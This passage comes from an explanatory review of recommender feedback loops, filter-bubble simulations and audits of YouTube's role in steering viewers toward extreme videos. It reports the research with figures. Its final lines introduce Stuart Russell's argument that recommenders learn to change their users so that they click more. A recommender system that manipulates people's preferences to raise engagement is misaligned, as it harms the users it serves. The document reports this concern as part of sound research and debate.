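| After 5 rounds | 88% | 80% | 73% |
| After 10 rounds | 98% | 86% | 76% |
| Eventually | 100% | 87% | 76% |

With 20 per cent exploration, B always gets at least 10 of every 100 recommendations, so it keeps attracting clicks, which earn it more recommendations. The feed still exaggerates the user's preference, and holding A at 60 per cent would require 48 per cent exploration.

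Exploration also reduces clicks. When A makes up 76 per cent of the feed, the user clicks on about 55 of every 100 recommendations, compared with 60 if the feed contained only A. A recommender that maximised immediate clicks and already had accurate estimates of the user's tastes would gain nothing by exploring.

Pariser complained that Netflix would suggest a film that a viewer will rate four stars over one with equal chances of five stars and one. The risky film averages only three stars, so the safe one is better for a single evening. But if the system is still learning what the viewer likes, the risky film may be the better suggestion, because a five-star surprise might reveal a whole genre that the viewer would enjoy for years.

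Some services deliberately add variety. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) gives the example of TikTok, whose For You page regularly runs a "similarity check" to make consecutive recommendations differ.

### Simulated audiences

On real platforms, each person's clicks affect what the system shows to others. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a community of 100 people with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived in each round, and everyone chose one based on how much they expected to like it and how high it ranked. An item ranked second had to look about 1.7 times as good as the item ranked first to be chosen.

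Researchers tested four common types of recommender, along with random suggestions and ideal ones based on people's true preferences. To measure how alike two people's choices were, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. When the recommenders trained only once, similar users' choices converged slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained in every round, on choices that their own suggestions had influenced, people's choices became more alike than under ideal recommendations. The convergence grew with each cycle, but people got no more value from what they chose. Those who got the least value generally converged the most.

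Chaney and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to correct for past recommendations by weighting the data. The weighting reduced the convergence and increased the value to users, so the problem in their simulation came at least partly from the training data.

Pariser feared that everyone would live in a different information universe, whereas these simulated users became more like one another. Chaney and colleagues suggest that both problems could arise when a recommender relies too heavily on a simplified picture of each user, which might push people towards the tastes of the majority or of a small group.

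Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, allowed tastes to change. In the simplest version of their model, showing someone an item changes their interest in it according to

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

where k is the strength of the feedback and b is a constant drift. Take b as zero and starting interest as 1. If k is 0.1, interest grows to about 2.6 after ten showings and continues to grow without limit. If k is −0.1, it falls to about 0.35 and approaches zero, as might happen with a song that someone hears too often.

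Jiang and colleagues call interest "degenerate" if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that if an item keeps appearing, this happens under fairly mild conditions. It is enough for interest to always have some chance of rising when above a certain threshold and of falling when below it.

In the simulation that followed, a user chose from 100 items, shown five at a time. Every recommender except a random one quickly narrowed to the five items that gained most from being shown. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly changed those interests faster than two that had to learn them. Random suggestions also produced extreme interests eventually, but much more slowly.

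The best remedies in the simulation were continuous random exploration and a stock of items that grew at least in proportion to time. With a fixed stock, exploration could only slow the process. Video and news services add items constantly, but this may not protect them, because an "item" in this model can also be a whole category, and the number of subjects that interest people grows far more slowly than the number of videos.

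These results depend on how people respond to repetition, which Jiang and colleagues assumed but did not measure. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) also criticises the researchers for treating users and items as independent, since collaborative filtering works by finding connections between the two. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee (2023), in *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation*, simulated political news recommendation using 40,000 real articles. Each article had labels for its topics and its political stance, from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). They based 500 simulated readers on five political types from a survey of Americans. They first trained the recommender on each reader's responses to 140 random articles. It then suggested five articles on each of 40,000 visits, and they retrained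 it after every 200 visits.

In one run, the readers' opinions could not change, but four of the five groups still read increasingly extreme articles. Only the politically mild "bystanders" did not. As in the loop with topics A and B, the feed exaggerated a stable preference.

In another run, each article a reader clicked on strengthened that reader's preference for its topic and stance. Readers' reading became even more extreme, and so did their recorded preferences. The change in recorded preferences is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model never reduces a preference and the score adds preferences up without adjusting for their total size. A left-leaning reader's score would therefore become more extreme even if the mix of articles they read stayed the same.

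Zhang and colleagues also tried re-ranking the suggestions to match each reader's original mix of interests. This slowed the movement towards extremes but did not stop it.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) based its simulation on the real purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. Simulated users accepted a recommendation with a set probability and otherwise chose for themselves.

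The paradox in the title is that recommendations can broaden what each person consumes while narrowing what everyone consumes in total. For example, four people might each listen to a different album. If a recommender then leads all four to listen to the same two albums instead, each person hears two albums rather than one, but the group as a whole hears two rather than four.

At the end of the simulations, people who accepted more recommendations tended to consume a wider variety. But when Barlacchi and colleagues held the acceptance rate constant and tracked people over time, individual variety fell with every recommender they tested. The acceptance rate affected the level of variety more than the decline. Some of the decline may therefore come from how the simulated people chose for themselves, because 40 per cent of the options they considered came from their own past favourites.

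### Experiments with a changing news ranking

A simulation that isolates a mechanism still cannot show that people behave as its model assumes. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues measured people's behaviour and then tested their model on a live ranking.

In the first experiment, 432 Americans saw lists of ten articles in random order. Each list covered one event and included two articles from each of five political positions. Participants chose one article to read and said whether they would like or share it. Moving an article up one place made people about 9 per cent more likely to click on it. Compared with chance, people with extreme views chose articles matching their position about one and a half times as often, and centrists about twice as often. The lists were not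 personalised, so the preference for like-minded news came from the readers.

About half of the people with extreme views said they would like or share the article they had read, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of moderates and centrists.

In the second experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed as others clicked. One version gave everyone the same list and counted only clicks. The other kept separate lists for left, centre and right, and counted a click followed by a like or share as 101 ordinary clicks. If half of extreme readers and 35 per cent of moderate ones like or share after clicking, an extreme reader's click counts as 51 ordinary clicks on average and a moderate reader's as 36, which gives extreme readers about 1.4 times as much influence as moderate ones over what their whole group sees.

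Under the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 per cent more often, and on centrist articles 15 to 20 per cent less often. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. Far-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 on the shared list to 3.2 on the list for right-leaning readers.

This is good evidence that the loop can operate with real people, although the setting was artificial. Participants had to choose an article, and the reward for likes and shares was very large. D'Ignazi and colleagues changed personalisation and the reward together, so only their simulations can separate the two effects, and in the simulations personalisation had the larger effect. Each combination of topic and version had only three separate rankings, and clicks within a ranking influence one another. The experiment measured what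 people chose to read but did not test whether it changed their opinions.

The participants' choices also changed the list for other people with similar politics, whereas Pariser had worried about each person's own history. The habits of the most active people in a group can therefore narrow the feed even for someone who has barely used the service.

### Measured diversity on real services

*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) notes that recent studies commonly treat a fall in the diversity of recommendations as a sign of a filter bubble. A fall alone is hard to interpret. A new account often gets a broad mixture because the service has no data about its owner, so almost any successful personalisation will narrow it. It is more useful to compare what a person sees with what the same person would have seen under a different system.

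Randomised experiments come closest to providing it. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 144 articles, points out that a control group on a shared platform is never completely isolated, because the choices of people who get recommendations can affect what everyone else sees and does.

Leaving aside the many separate audits of YouTube, the recent evidence is mixed. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports an experiment with *Washington Post* readers in which AI search spread collective attention more widely and gave readers more information in common. Pariser predicted the opposite, but the result may not apply to feeds, because people use a search tool to ask for something.

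An audit of Chinese video services found that the range of video categories narrowed. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to imitate two real people's viewing habits and gave the agents new accounts on Bilibili. The researchers counted the number of categories in each run of 50 videos. After 800 videos, this number had fallen by 20 per cent for one agent and 40 per cent for the other.

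The researchers then reversed the agents' habits, so that they watched for longer what they had previously skipped. The researchers scored the change in recommendations from 0 (the same mix of categories) to 1 (no overlap). Bilibili scored 0.34 for one agent and 0.27 for the other. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, scored 0.29 and 0.11. The change in behaviour altered the feed, but some old categories remained. On Bilibili, for example, comedy fell from 17.5 to 6.25 per cent of the first agent's recommendations.

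Two people are too few to represent a platform's audience, and the agents imitated them only roughly. The first agent's predictions of viewing time were off by 5.1 seconds on average, and the person it copied watched a typical video for only 7.8 seconds. The audit also measured categories such as comedy and music, which reveal little about political viewpoints.

At Netflix, the current recommender appears to spread viewing more widely than simpler ones would. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled how two million American users chose among about 7,000 films and series. They measured concentration by squaring each title's share of viewing and adding the results. Two titles with half the viewing each would score 0.5, while a 90–10 split would score 0.82.

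In one model, recommending the most popular titles to everyone increased concentration by 42.5 per cent and reduced viewing by 12 per cent. A standard recommendation method from about 2015 increased concentration by 37.5 per cent and reduced viewing by 4 per cent. Random recommendations lowered concentration by only 2.5 per cent and reduced viewing by 16 per cent. The model's predictions agreed well with the results of a five-week experiment that changed the prominence of different kinds of title for millions of users.

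All but one of the researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the other had been a paid contractor. They also measured viewing across the whole audience, rather than for each viewer. If half of Netflix's viewers watched only crime dramas and the other half only comedies, total viewing could be spread evenly across many titles even though each person watched a narrow range.

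The same limitation applies to an experiment at the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) compared the newspaper's usual ranking with one in which personalisation supplied 20 per cent of the score. It measured the spread of attention across the newspaper's sections with the Gini index, which is 0 when all get equal attention and approaches 1 when one gets nearly all of it. Over 34 days, personalisation lowered the index from 0.650 to 0.615 for the articles readers saw and from 0.552 to 0.542 for those they clicked on. The click rate rose by 14.6 per cent.

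Personalisation therefore spread attention slightly more evenly between sections such as world news and culture. It may have done so by sending each reader to their own favourite section. The figures do not show whether readers saw a wider range of political views. Editors still controlled most of the ranking, so a fully personalised feed might have a different effect.

Holzleitner and colleagues also describe a 2019 test on about 1,100 readers of a Dutch financial newspaper. Giving more weight to recent articles made the recommendations more diverse without significantly reducing their accuracy. A service may therefore add some variety with less loss of accuracy than the example with topics A and B suggests, especially if its existing ranking is not the best possible.

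Evidence that recommendations narrow what individual users consume is stronger for music. Barlacchi and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which recommendations reduced the diversity of people's listening, but conclude that field studies of consumption often conflict. The studies cover services that recommend different things, and they vary in whether they measure each person's choices or all users' choices together.

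### The part played by users' own choices

People can also narrow their own feeds when they have more control. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a news recommender that let readers see and adjust the topics and political positions it favoured. The system helped them realise they were in a filter bubble. Many then moved their settings from the extreme left or right to the centre, which made the articles they saw less politically diverse. A feed of only centrist articles contains fewer viewpoints than a mixture of left, right and centre.

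Other studies that compare users with algorithms also found that users play a large role. In a simulation with film ratings, *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* found that changing how users responded affected diversity more than changing the recommender did. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that people's own choices contributed more to political echo chambers than the ranking did. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the ranking learns from earlier choices and then influences later ones.

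Jiang and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Flaxman, Goel and Rao that linked online services both to greater political distance between users and to more exposure to the side they liked less. Both can happen at once. For example, two people who read the same centrist newspaper might move online, where one reads 80 per cent left-wing and 20 per cent right-wing articles and the other does the reverse. Their reading would then be much further apart, although each would see more of the opposing side than before.

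## Audits since 2018 of whether YouTube leads viewers to extreme videos

Pariser worried that personalisation would keep people close to the views they already held. In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued instead, in the *New York Times*, that YouTube moved people towards extremes. She suggested that it might be "one of the most powerful radicalising instruments of the 21st century". *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* recounts her examples, in which videos of Donald Trump led to videos featuring white supremacists and Holocaust deniers, and videos of Bernie Sanders led to left-wing conspiracy theories.

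Tufekci inferred that the recommender had detected a preference among people for material more extreme than what they started with. She cited Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had written a program to collect the recommendations that followed searches for "Trump" or "Clinton". The recommendations tended to favour the candidate named in the search. *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, objects that favouring a candidate is neither extremism nor radicalisation.

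Newspapers and websites also accused YouTube of leading viewers to extreme videos. The American magazine *Reason* (2022) quotes a 2018 Daily Beast headline calling YouTube's algorithm a "far-right radicalization factory". It also quotes Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, who wrote in 2019 that he had heard countless versions of the same story, in which an aimless young man visits YouTube and is won over by far-right creators.

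Chaslot later co-wrote *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020), which applies the idea of a feedback loop to conspiracy theories. Conspiracy videos are novel and provocative, so they attract more engagement than most videos, and the recommender suggests them more often. YouTube denied that extreme content attracts more engagement and said its suggestions covered a spectrum of opinion. Faddoul and his co-authors replied that people offered a spectrum tend to choose what fits their existing views, and that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had said extreme content does increase engagement on social media.

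YouTube leads viewers to extreme videos only if it suggests them to people who were not already watching them, and those people then watch more of them than they otherwise would. Liu and colleagues ran an experiment on a separate question, whether the videos change anyone's attitudes.

### Four ways to test the charge

Researchers outside YouTube have used four main methods, and each leaves out something that matters.

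| Method | What researchers record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl without a login | Recommendations for a visitor with no viewing history | What YouTube suggests by default | Personalisation, and what people click on |
| Sock puppets (automated accounts that imitate users) | Recommendations after a viewing history that the researchers chose | How suggestions respond to that history | Whether real people have such histories or follow the suggestions |
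| Panel of real users | What people watch and, in some studies, what YouTube suggested to them | Who watches extreme videos and how they reach them | What the same people would have watched with other recommendations |
| Counterfactual bots | What bots watch after copying a real person's history, when some continue that person's path and others follow recommendations | How a person's own path differs from recommendations alone | What the person would have done on a site with no recommendations |

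An invented example shows why the comparison in the last row matters. A man watches 20 videos in a week, 10 of them far-right. A sock puppet with the same history follows 20 recommendations, 6 of them far-right. The man would therefore have watched fewer far-right videos if he had followed the recommendations. An audit that used only the sock puppet could not show this. It would report that 30 per cent of the recommendations were far-right, which sounds like evidence against YouTube. If the man had chosen only 2 far-right videos himself, the sock puppet's 6 would count against the recommender.

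A randomised experiment by YouTube would be a better test than any of these audits. Pappalardo and colleagues note that platforms routinely run such experiments to increase engagement but restrict outsiders' access to the results.

### Commenters who moved to alt-right channels

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large quantitative test. It used comments, which are public, and sorted 349 channels into four groups. Alt-right channels supported fringe ideas such as a white ethnostate. "Alt-lite" channels denied being white supremacist but often flirted with related conspiracy theories. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The fourth group, large media channels, served as a comparison.

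The researchers used more than 72 million comments to identify people who had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017. About 12 per cent of those they could still trace in 2018, or more than 60,000 people, commented on an alt-right video that year. The figure was about 5 per cent for people who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40 per cent of alt-right commenters in 2018 had earlier commented only on the two milder groups, while no more than 6 per cent had started with the media channels.

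Many people therefore moved from milder channels to alt-right ones, but comments don't show how they found those channels. A commenter could have followed a recommendation, a link from another site or a friend's advice. About two thirds of the 12 per cent commented on only one or two alt-right videos, and some of them may have been disagreeing with the video. Alt-right channels had also published little before 2016, so people who already sympathised with them had much more to watch afterwards.

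### What YouTube suggested to visitors without a history

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019, without logging in, and simulated a visitor who followed five recommendations at random. At the time, YouTube recommended related channels as well as videos. A simulated visitor who started from an alt-lite channel and followed channel recommendations reached an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. One who followed video recommendations did so about once in 2,000 attempts, even though the simulation ignored the more than 75 per cent of suggested videos that came from outside the channels studied. The evidence for an algorithmic path to the alt-right therefore came mainly from channel recommendations, and the researchers said they could not draw firm conclusions about the recommender's role in the migration of commenters.

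In *Algorithmic Extremism* (2020), Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev categorised nearly 800 political channels and found that YouTube's recommendations favoured mainstream channels over fringe ones. McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, pointed out that the result applied only to new users with no viewing history. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues noted in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) that 16 per cent of the paths in Ledwich and Zaitsev's study still led from moderate channels to extreme ones. Ledwich and Zaitsev repeated their work in 2022 with personalised accounts. They found moderate filter bubbles, and that YouTube personalised the homepage more than the suggestions that follow a video.

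These crawls took place after or around the time YouTube announced, in January 2019, that it would recommend fewer borderline videos. Faddoul and colleagues started earlier, so they could compare recommendations before and after the change. Each day from October 2018 to February 2020, they recorded the first 20 recommendations that followed the latest video on each of more than 1,000 news and information channels, collecting over 8 million in total. A classifier used each video's title, description, transcript and comments to estimate how likely the video was to promote a conspiracy theory. In a separate set of 340 videos that the researchers checked by hand, 78 per cent of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86 per cent of the conspiratorial ones.

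Conspiracy videos made up almost 10 per cent of these recommendations at their peak in late 2018. The share fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3 per cent in early June. This decline independently supports YouTube's claim that it had reduced such recommendations, although the 70 per cent fall the company reported was in watch time, which a crawl cannot measure.

The improvement looks smaller when recommendations are weighted by the popularity of the videos they appear beside, which gives a better estimate of how many people see them. On this measure the share peaked at about 6 per cent and then fell, but it rose again after May 2019. By February 2020 it was only 40 per cent below its level when YouTube announced the policy. By then YouTube seldom promoted the subjects it had publicly named, such as flat-earth theories and miracle cures. It still recommended videos about QAnon,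 which alleges a secret plot within the American government, and others claiming that the world was about to end or that climate change was a hoax.

None of the three crawls used accounts with a viewing history, which is the weakness McCann identified. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* concluded that the recommender can lead people to problematic videos, but noted that restricted access to YouTube limits the methods researchers can use.

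### What trained accounts saw

Earlier research had suggested that viewing history might matter a great deal. *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble* (O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues, 2013) found that someone who opened an extreme-right video was highly likely to be recommended more. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* compared YouTube, Reddit and Gab, taking personalisation into account, and found that YouTube promoted extreme videos to accounts that had watched far-right ones.

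In the largest sock-puppet audit, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) tested whether YouTube's recommendations become more extreme as viewing continues. They trained 100,000 accounts by having each watch 100 videos from one of five political positions, for 30 seconds per video. They then recorded each account's homepage and followed a trail of up to 20 "up next" suggestions.

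They estimated a video's politics from the Twitter users who had shared it. If R is the number of prominent right-wing accounts those users followed, and L the number of prominent left-wing ones, the video's slant is

slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

With 30 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones, a video's slant is (30 − 10)/40, or +0.5. Videos of +0.6 and above counted as very right, and those below −0.6 as very left.

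Homepages mostly matched the accounts' politics. The first suggested video was very right for 65.5 per cent of the very-right accounts and very left for 58 per cent of the very-left ones. Still, about 16 per cent of the very-left accounts and 8 per cent of the very-right ones got a first suggestion from the other side.

The trails showed little escalation. Between the start and the twentieth video, the average slant of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched rose from +0.77 to +0.79. For very-left accounts watching very-left videos, it moved from −0.75 to −0.79. These averages cover only videos already classed as very right or very left, so they don't measure whether such videos became more common. By a separate measure, very-right accounts got 1.7 times as many very-right videos after one suggestion as at the start of the trail, and 1.37 times as many after 20. There was no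 corresponding growth for very-left accounts.

Haroon and colleagues also counted suggestions from 4,150 channels that earlier studies had listed as problematic. These channels' share of suggestions rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth and later declined. About 36 per cent of the accounts received at least one such suggestion. This figure is much higher than the share because the chance of receiving at least one grows with each suggestion. If each of 20 suggestions has a 2 per cent chance of coming from a problematic channel, the chance of receiving at least one is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰). The lists were broad, covering socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web as well as white nationalists and QAnon.

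In the 2022 version, the researchers wrote that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content", based on slants that rose by 0.05 or 0.06 along the trail, but in the published version they described these increases as too small to be meaningful. They still believed that the recommender leaned to the right, since even the centrist accounts got more right-leaning videos than centrist or left-leaning ones. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, concluded the opposite using 360 logged-in bots. The direction of any overall political lean therefore seems to depend on how researchers train the accounts and classify the videos.

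### Who watches extreme videos

Unlike sock puppets, which follow every suggestion, people ignore most of them. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 people from 2016 to 2019 to study what they watched. Viewers of far-right channels were a small and stable share of those who watched news. The researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing, or that "anti-woke" channels clearly served as a gateway to it. People did not watch more radical videos as a session went on, and those who watched radical videos on YouTube tended to visit similar sites elsewhere. They concluded that viewing mostly reflected existing preferences.

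This panel is valuable because it includes the years before the 2019 change, but it recorded only the pages people opened, so it could not show how many extreme videos YouTube had offered them.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record both what 1,181 Americans watched and what YouTube suggested to them in the second half of 2020. They recruited extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed resentment towards women or racial minorities, then weighted the results to represent the adult population.

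Over the study, 15.4 per cent of participants watched a video from an "alternative" channel (a category similar to the earlier panel's anti-woke channels), and 6.1 per cent watched one from an extremist channel. Most of these viewers watched very little. About seven people, or 0.6 per cent of participants, accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. The exact share is uncertain because the group is so small.

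People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 per cent of views of extremist videos, and the corresponding figure for alternative channels was 93 per cent. About half of the views of each kind came from links outside YouTube, compared with 41 or 42 per cent for other videos. Attitudes that participants had expressed in a 2018 survey also predicted their viewing. The researchers estimated that someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week and someone with the highest score for 383 minutes, although the second estimate was very uncertain. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not after the researchers accounted for sexism.

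Chen, Nyhan and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, using four increasingly strict conditions.

| Condition added at each step | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel is of a more extreme type than the one just watched | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person does not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
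| The person subscribes to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only about one visit in 10,000 met all four conditions, which is strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations seldom introduced people to such channels in late 2020. But the test counts only the introduction. Someone who follows a recommendation to an extremist channel and subscribes that evening drops out of the strictest count, even if they go on to follow many more recommendations for extremist videos. People whom YouTube had introduced to these channels before 2019 would also appear in the study as subscribers who were already resentful. For these reasons the researchers describe their figures as lower bounds.

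Even a low rate can involve many people. If the 3 per cent applied to all of YouTube's more than 250 million American users, it would amount to about 7.5 million people over a similar period.

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, examined whether people who became more extreme had watched different videos. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about their support for illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration. They had enough viewing data for 52 people whose support had grown substantially and 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The 52 watched videos with 6.8 per cent more angry language and 13 per cent more language of grievance than the videos watched by the 286.

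The study did not isolate the recommender's effect, and the changes over time do not suggest a rabbit hole. The 52 people's exposure to angry language fell by 31 per cent between the first and last quarters of the year. It was already high at the start, so angry people may have sought out angry videos. The researchers also found that changes in what channels produced generally came before changes in what people watched. Among those who grew more extreme, the anger in what the audience watched also influenced the anger in what channels produced.

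### Recommendations compared with a viewer's own path

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to separate the recommender's effect from that of the viewer's preferences. They selected 125 real viewing histories from a panel that ran from October 2021 to December 2022, most of them from people who watched far-right channels. Such histories made up only 1.12 per cent of the full sample, so a random selection would have contained too few.

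For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations: one always took the first suggestion beside the video, one picked at random from the top 30 suggestions there, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers defined the viewer's preference as

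preference = partisanship of the person's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

A positive value means that the person's own path was more partisan than the recommendations.

The difference was positive for all three kinds of recommendation. It was small for people who watched centrist news and grew with the number of far-right videos in the history. Each additional far-right video increased the difference for the first recommendation by about 0.003, on a scale whose standard deviation was 0.08. Twenty far-right videos among the first 60 would therefore add about 0.06, or three quarters of a standard deviation. The recommended paths did not become more extreme as they went on. The researchers found similar results in a separate test with far-left viewers.

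In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist watched. Far-right suggestions beside the video almost disappeared after 30 to 40 videos. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and they declined more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history. Someone who loses interest in such videos may therefore keep seeing them on the homepage for some time.

The main result is good evidence that passively following recommendations leads to milder videos than committed partisans watch. It does not show that those partisans would have watched as many extreme videos without the recommender, because their viewing histories probably included videos that YouTube had recommended. People also choose selectively from what they are offered. In the data from Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 54 per cent of the suggestions shown beside extremist videos led to alternative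 or extremist channels, compared with 74 per cent of the suggestions that people followed. A bot that picks at random behaves differently from a partisan who looks through the same list for the most partisan video. The recommender can therefore suggest milder videos than its most partisan users choose and still help them find what they want.

### Audits published in 2026

Recent audits have looked at influences and harms that the American studies of radicalisation mostly left out.

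Earlier sock puppets had histories only on YouTube, but Google also collects data about visits to many other websites. For *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) sent 100 automated browsers to news sites and then compared the browsers' YouTube recommendations with claims that fact-checkers had found false. In Chrome, which allowed tracking, the average similarity rose by 0.0134 on a scale from −1 to 1. It did not rise in Brave, which blocks tracking.

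The increase is tiny, and a video that debunks a false claim may resemble the claim as closely as one that repeats it. These preliminary results matter more for how researchers interpret panel data. Hosseinmardi and colleagues took the similarity between people's viewing on YouTube and their browsing elsewhere as a sign of personal preference. If YouTube uses that browsing to choose recommendations, the recommender could be causing some of the similarity.

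The French audit again used accounts without a history. For *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues ran more than 12,000 sessions between 17 January and 10 April 2022, during the presidential campaign. Each bot opened a random video in YouTube's national news section and let autoplay choose the next four. The bots recorded 1.31 million recommendations.

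From the first to the fifth video, recommendations for established television, radio, press and online news outlets fell by 28.6 per cent, while those for creators native to YouTube rose by 27.5 per cent. Among politicians' own channels, the far left and far right received almost all the recommendations. The counts used in the statistical models were about 88,000 recommendations for the far left, 15,000 for the far right and 1,000 for the centre, moderate left and moderate right combined. The paper also gives much higher totals for the far left and far right, but these exceed the number of recommendations for all YouTube-native creators, so the lower counts are more plausible.

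The imbalance was present from the first video and grew only slightly, so autoplay did not lead viewers gradually towards extremes. The imbalance may partly reflect who was making videos. Only five channels of the moderate left and two of the centre were among the 1,000 most recommended sources, and the audit did not measure how many videos each party had uploaded. It would also have counted a television channel's interview with a centrist as television, not as centrist content. Even so, viewers who wanted to hear directly from politicians would have found mostly one kind of politician.

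*Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) investigated parents' fears in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube was encouraging their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. Sock-puppet accounts imitated children's searches and viewing in Bishkek, the capital, and in a village where people rarely speak Russian. Research assistants then identified the languages in 10,741 videos. In both places, YouTube mostly recommended videos in languages other than Kyrgyz. Accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts did.

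This is a clear example of an effect outside the exchange between viewer and platform, though it does not involve extremism. A child may enjoy every Russian cartoon while the family and the wider community lose something they value. The audit also found remedies that do not depend on YouTube, such as sharing a device across generations, which significantly reduced the proportion of Russian recommendations. The researchers could not draw a similar conclusion about French in Algeria, where YouTube most often recommended recitations from the Quran.

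### Why the findings differ and where they agree

Timing explains some of the disagreement. Tufekci and Chaslot described YouTube before it demoted borderline videos, while most of the reassuring evidence comes from later. The fall in conspiracy recommendations during 2019 suggests that the earlier critics may have been right about the system they saw. The panel that began in 2016 is evidence against large-scale radicalisation in those years, but it isn't conclusive because it lacks records of what YouTube recommended. Nobody outside YouTube can recreate the old system to check.

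The choice between bots and people also affects an audit's results. About 36 per cent of Haroon and colleagues' sock puppets encountered a problematic channel, but only 3 per cent of the people studied by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues followed a recommendation that met the strict definition of a rabbit hole. Both figures can be accurate because the first measures what YouTube would offer a viewer who followed its recommendations, using a broad list of channels. The second measures what people clicked on, from a narrower list, and excludes existing subscribers.

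Averages can also hide effects on the people of greatest concern. If seven people in a thousand watch most of the extremist videos, a recommender could make their viewing much worse while barely changing the average. The study with counterfactual bots oversampled heavy viewers to address this, and still found that recommendations were milder than those viewers' own choices.

There is now strong evidence that, since 2019, YouTube has seldom led ordinary viewers step by step from mainstream to extremist videos. The evidence is equally strong that it recommends more extremist videos to people who already watch them, and that this audience is small, committed and often subscribed to the channels. A recommender that optimised only for viewers' satisfaction would produce this pattern, because it would give willing viewers what they want. These recommendations can do harm even if they convert no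 one new, because they help creators of extremist videos keep an audience and earn money from it.

These conclusions are best supported for English-language videos watched on computers in the United States. The panel by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues and the viewing histories used for the counterfactual bots both excluded mobile devices. The main audits tested the homepage, autoplay and suggestions beside videos or on channel pages. Their results may not apply to Shorts, where viewers swipe through a continuous feed and can reveal a preference every few seconds.

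## Whether a recommender can learn to change its users, a question from 2019

An audit can show what a recommender suggests, but not whether it suggests an extreme video because people tend to click on it straight away or because watching it makes them click more later. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that social media recommenders learn to change people so that they click more.

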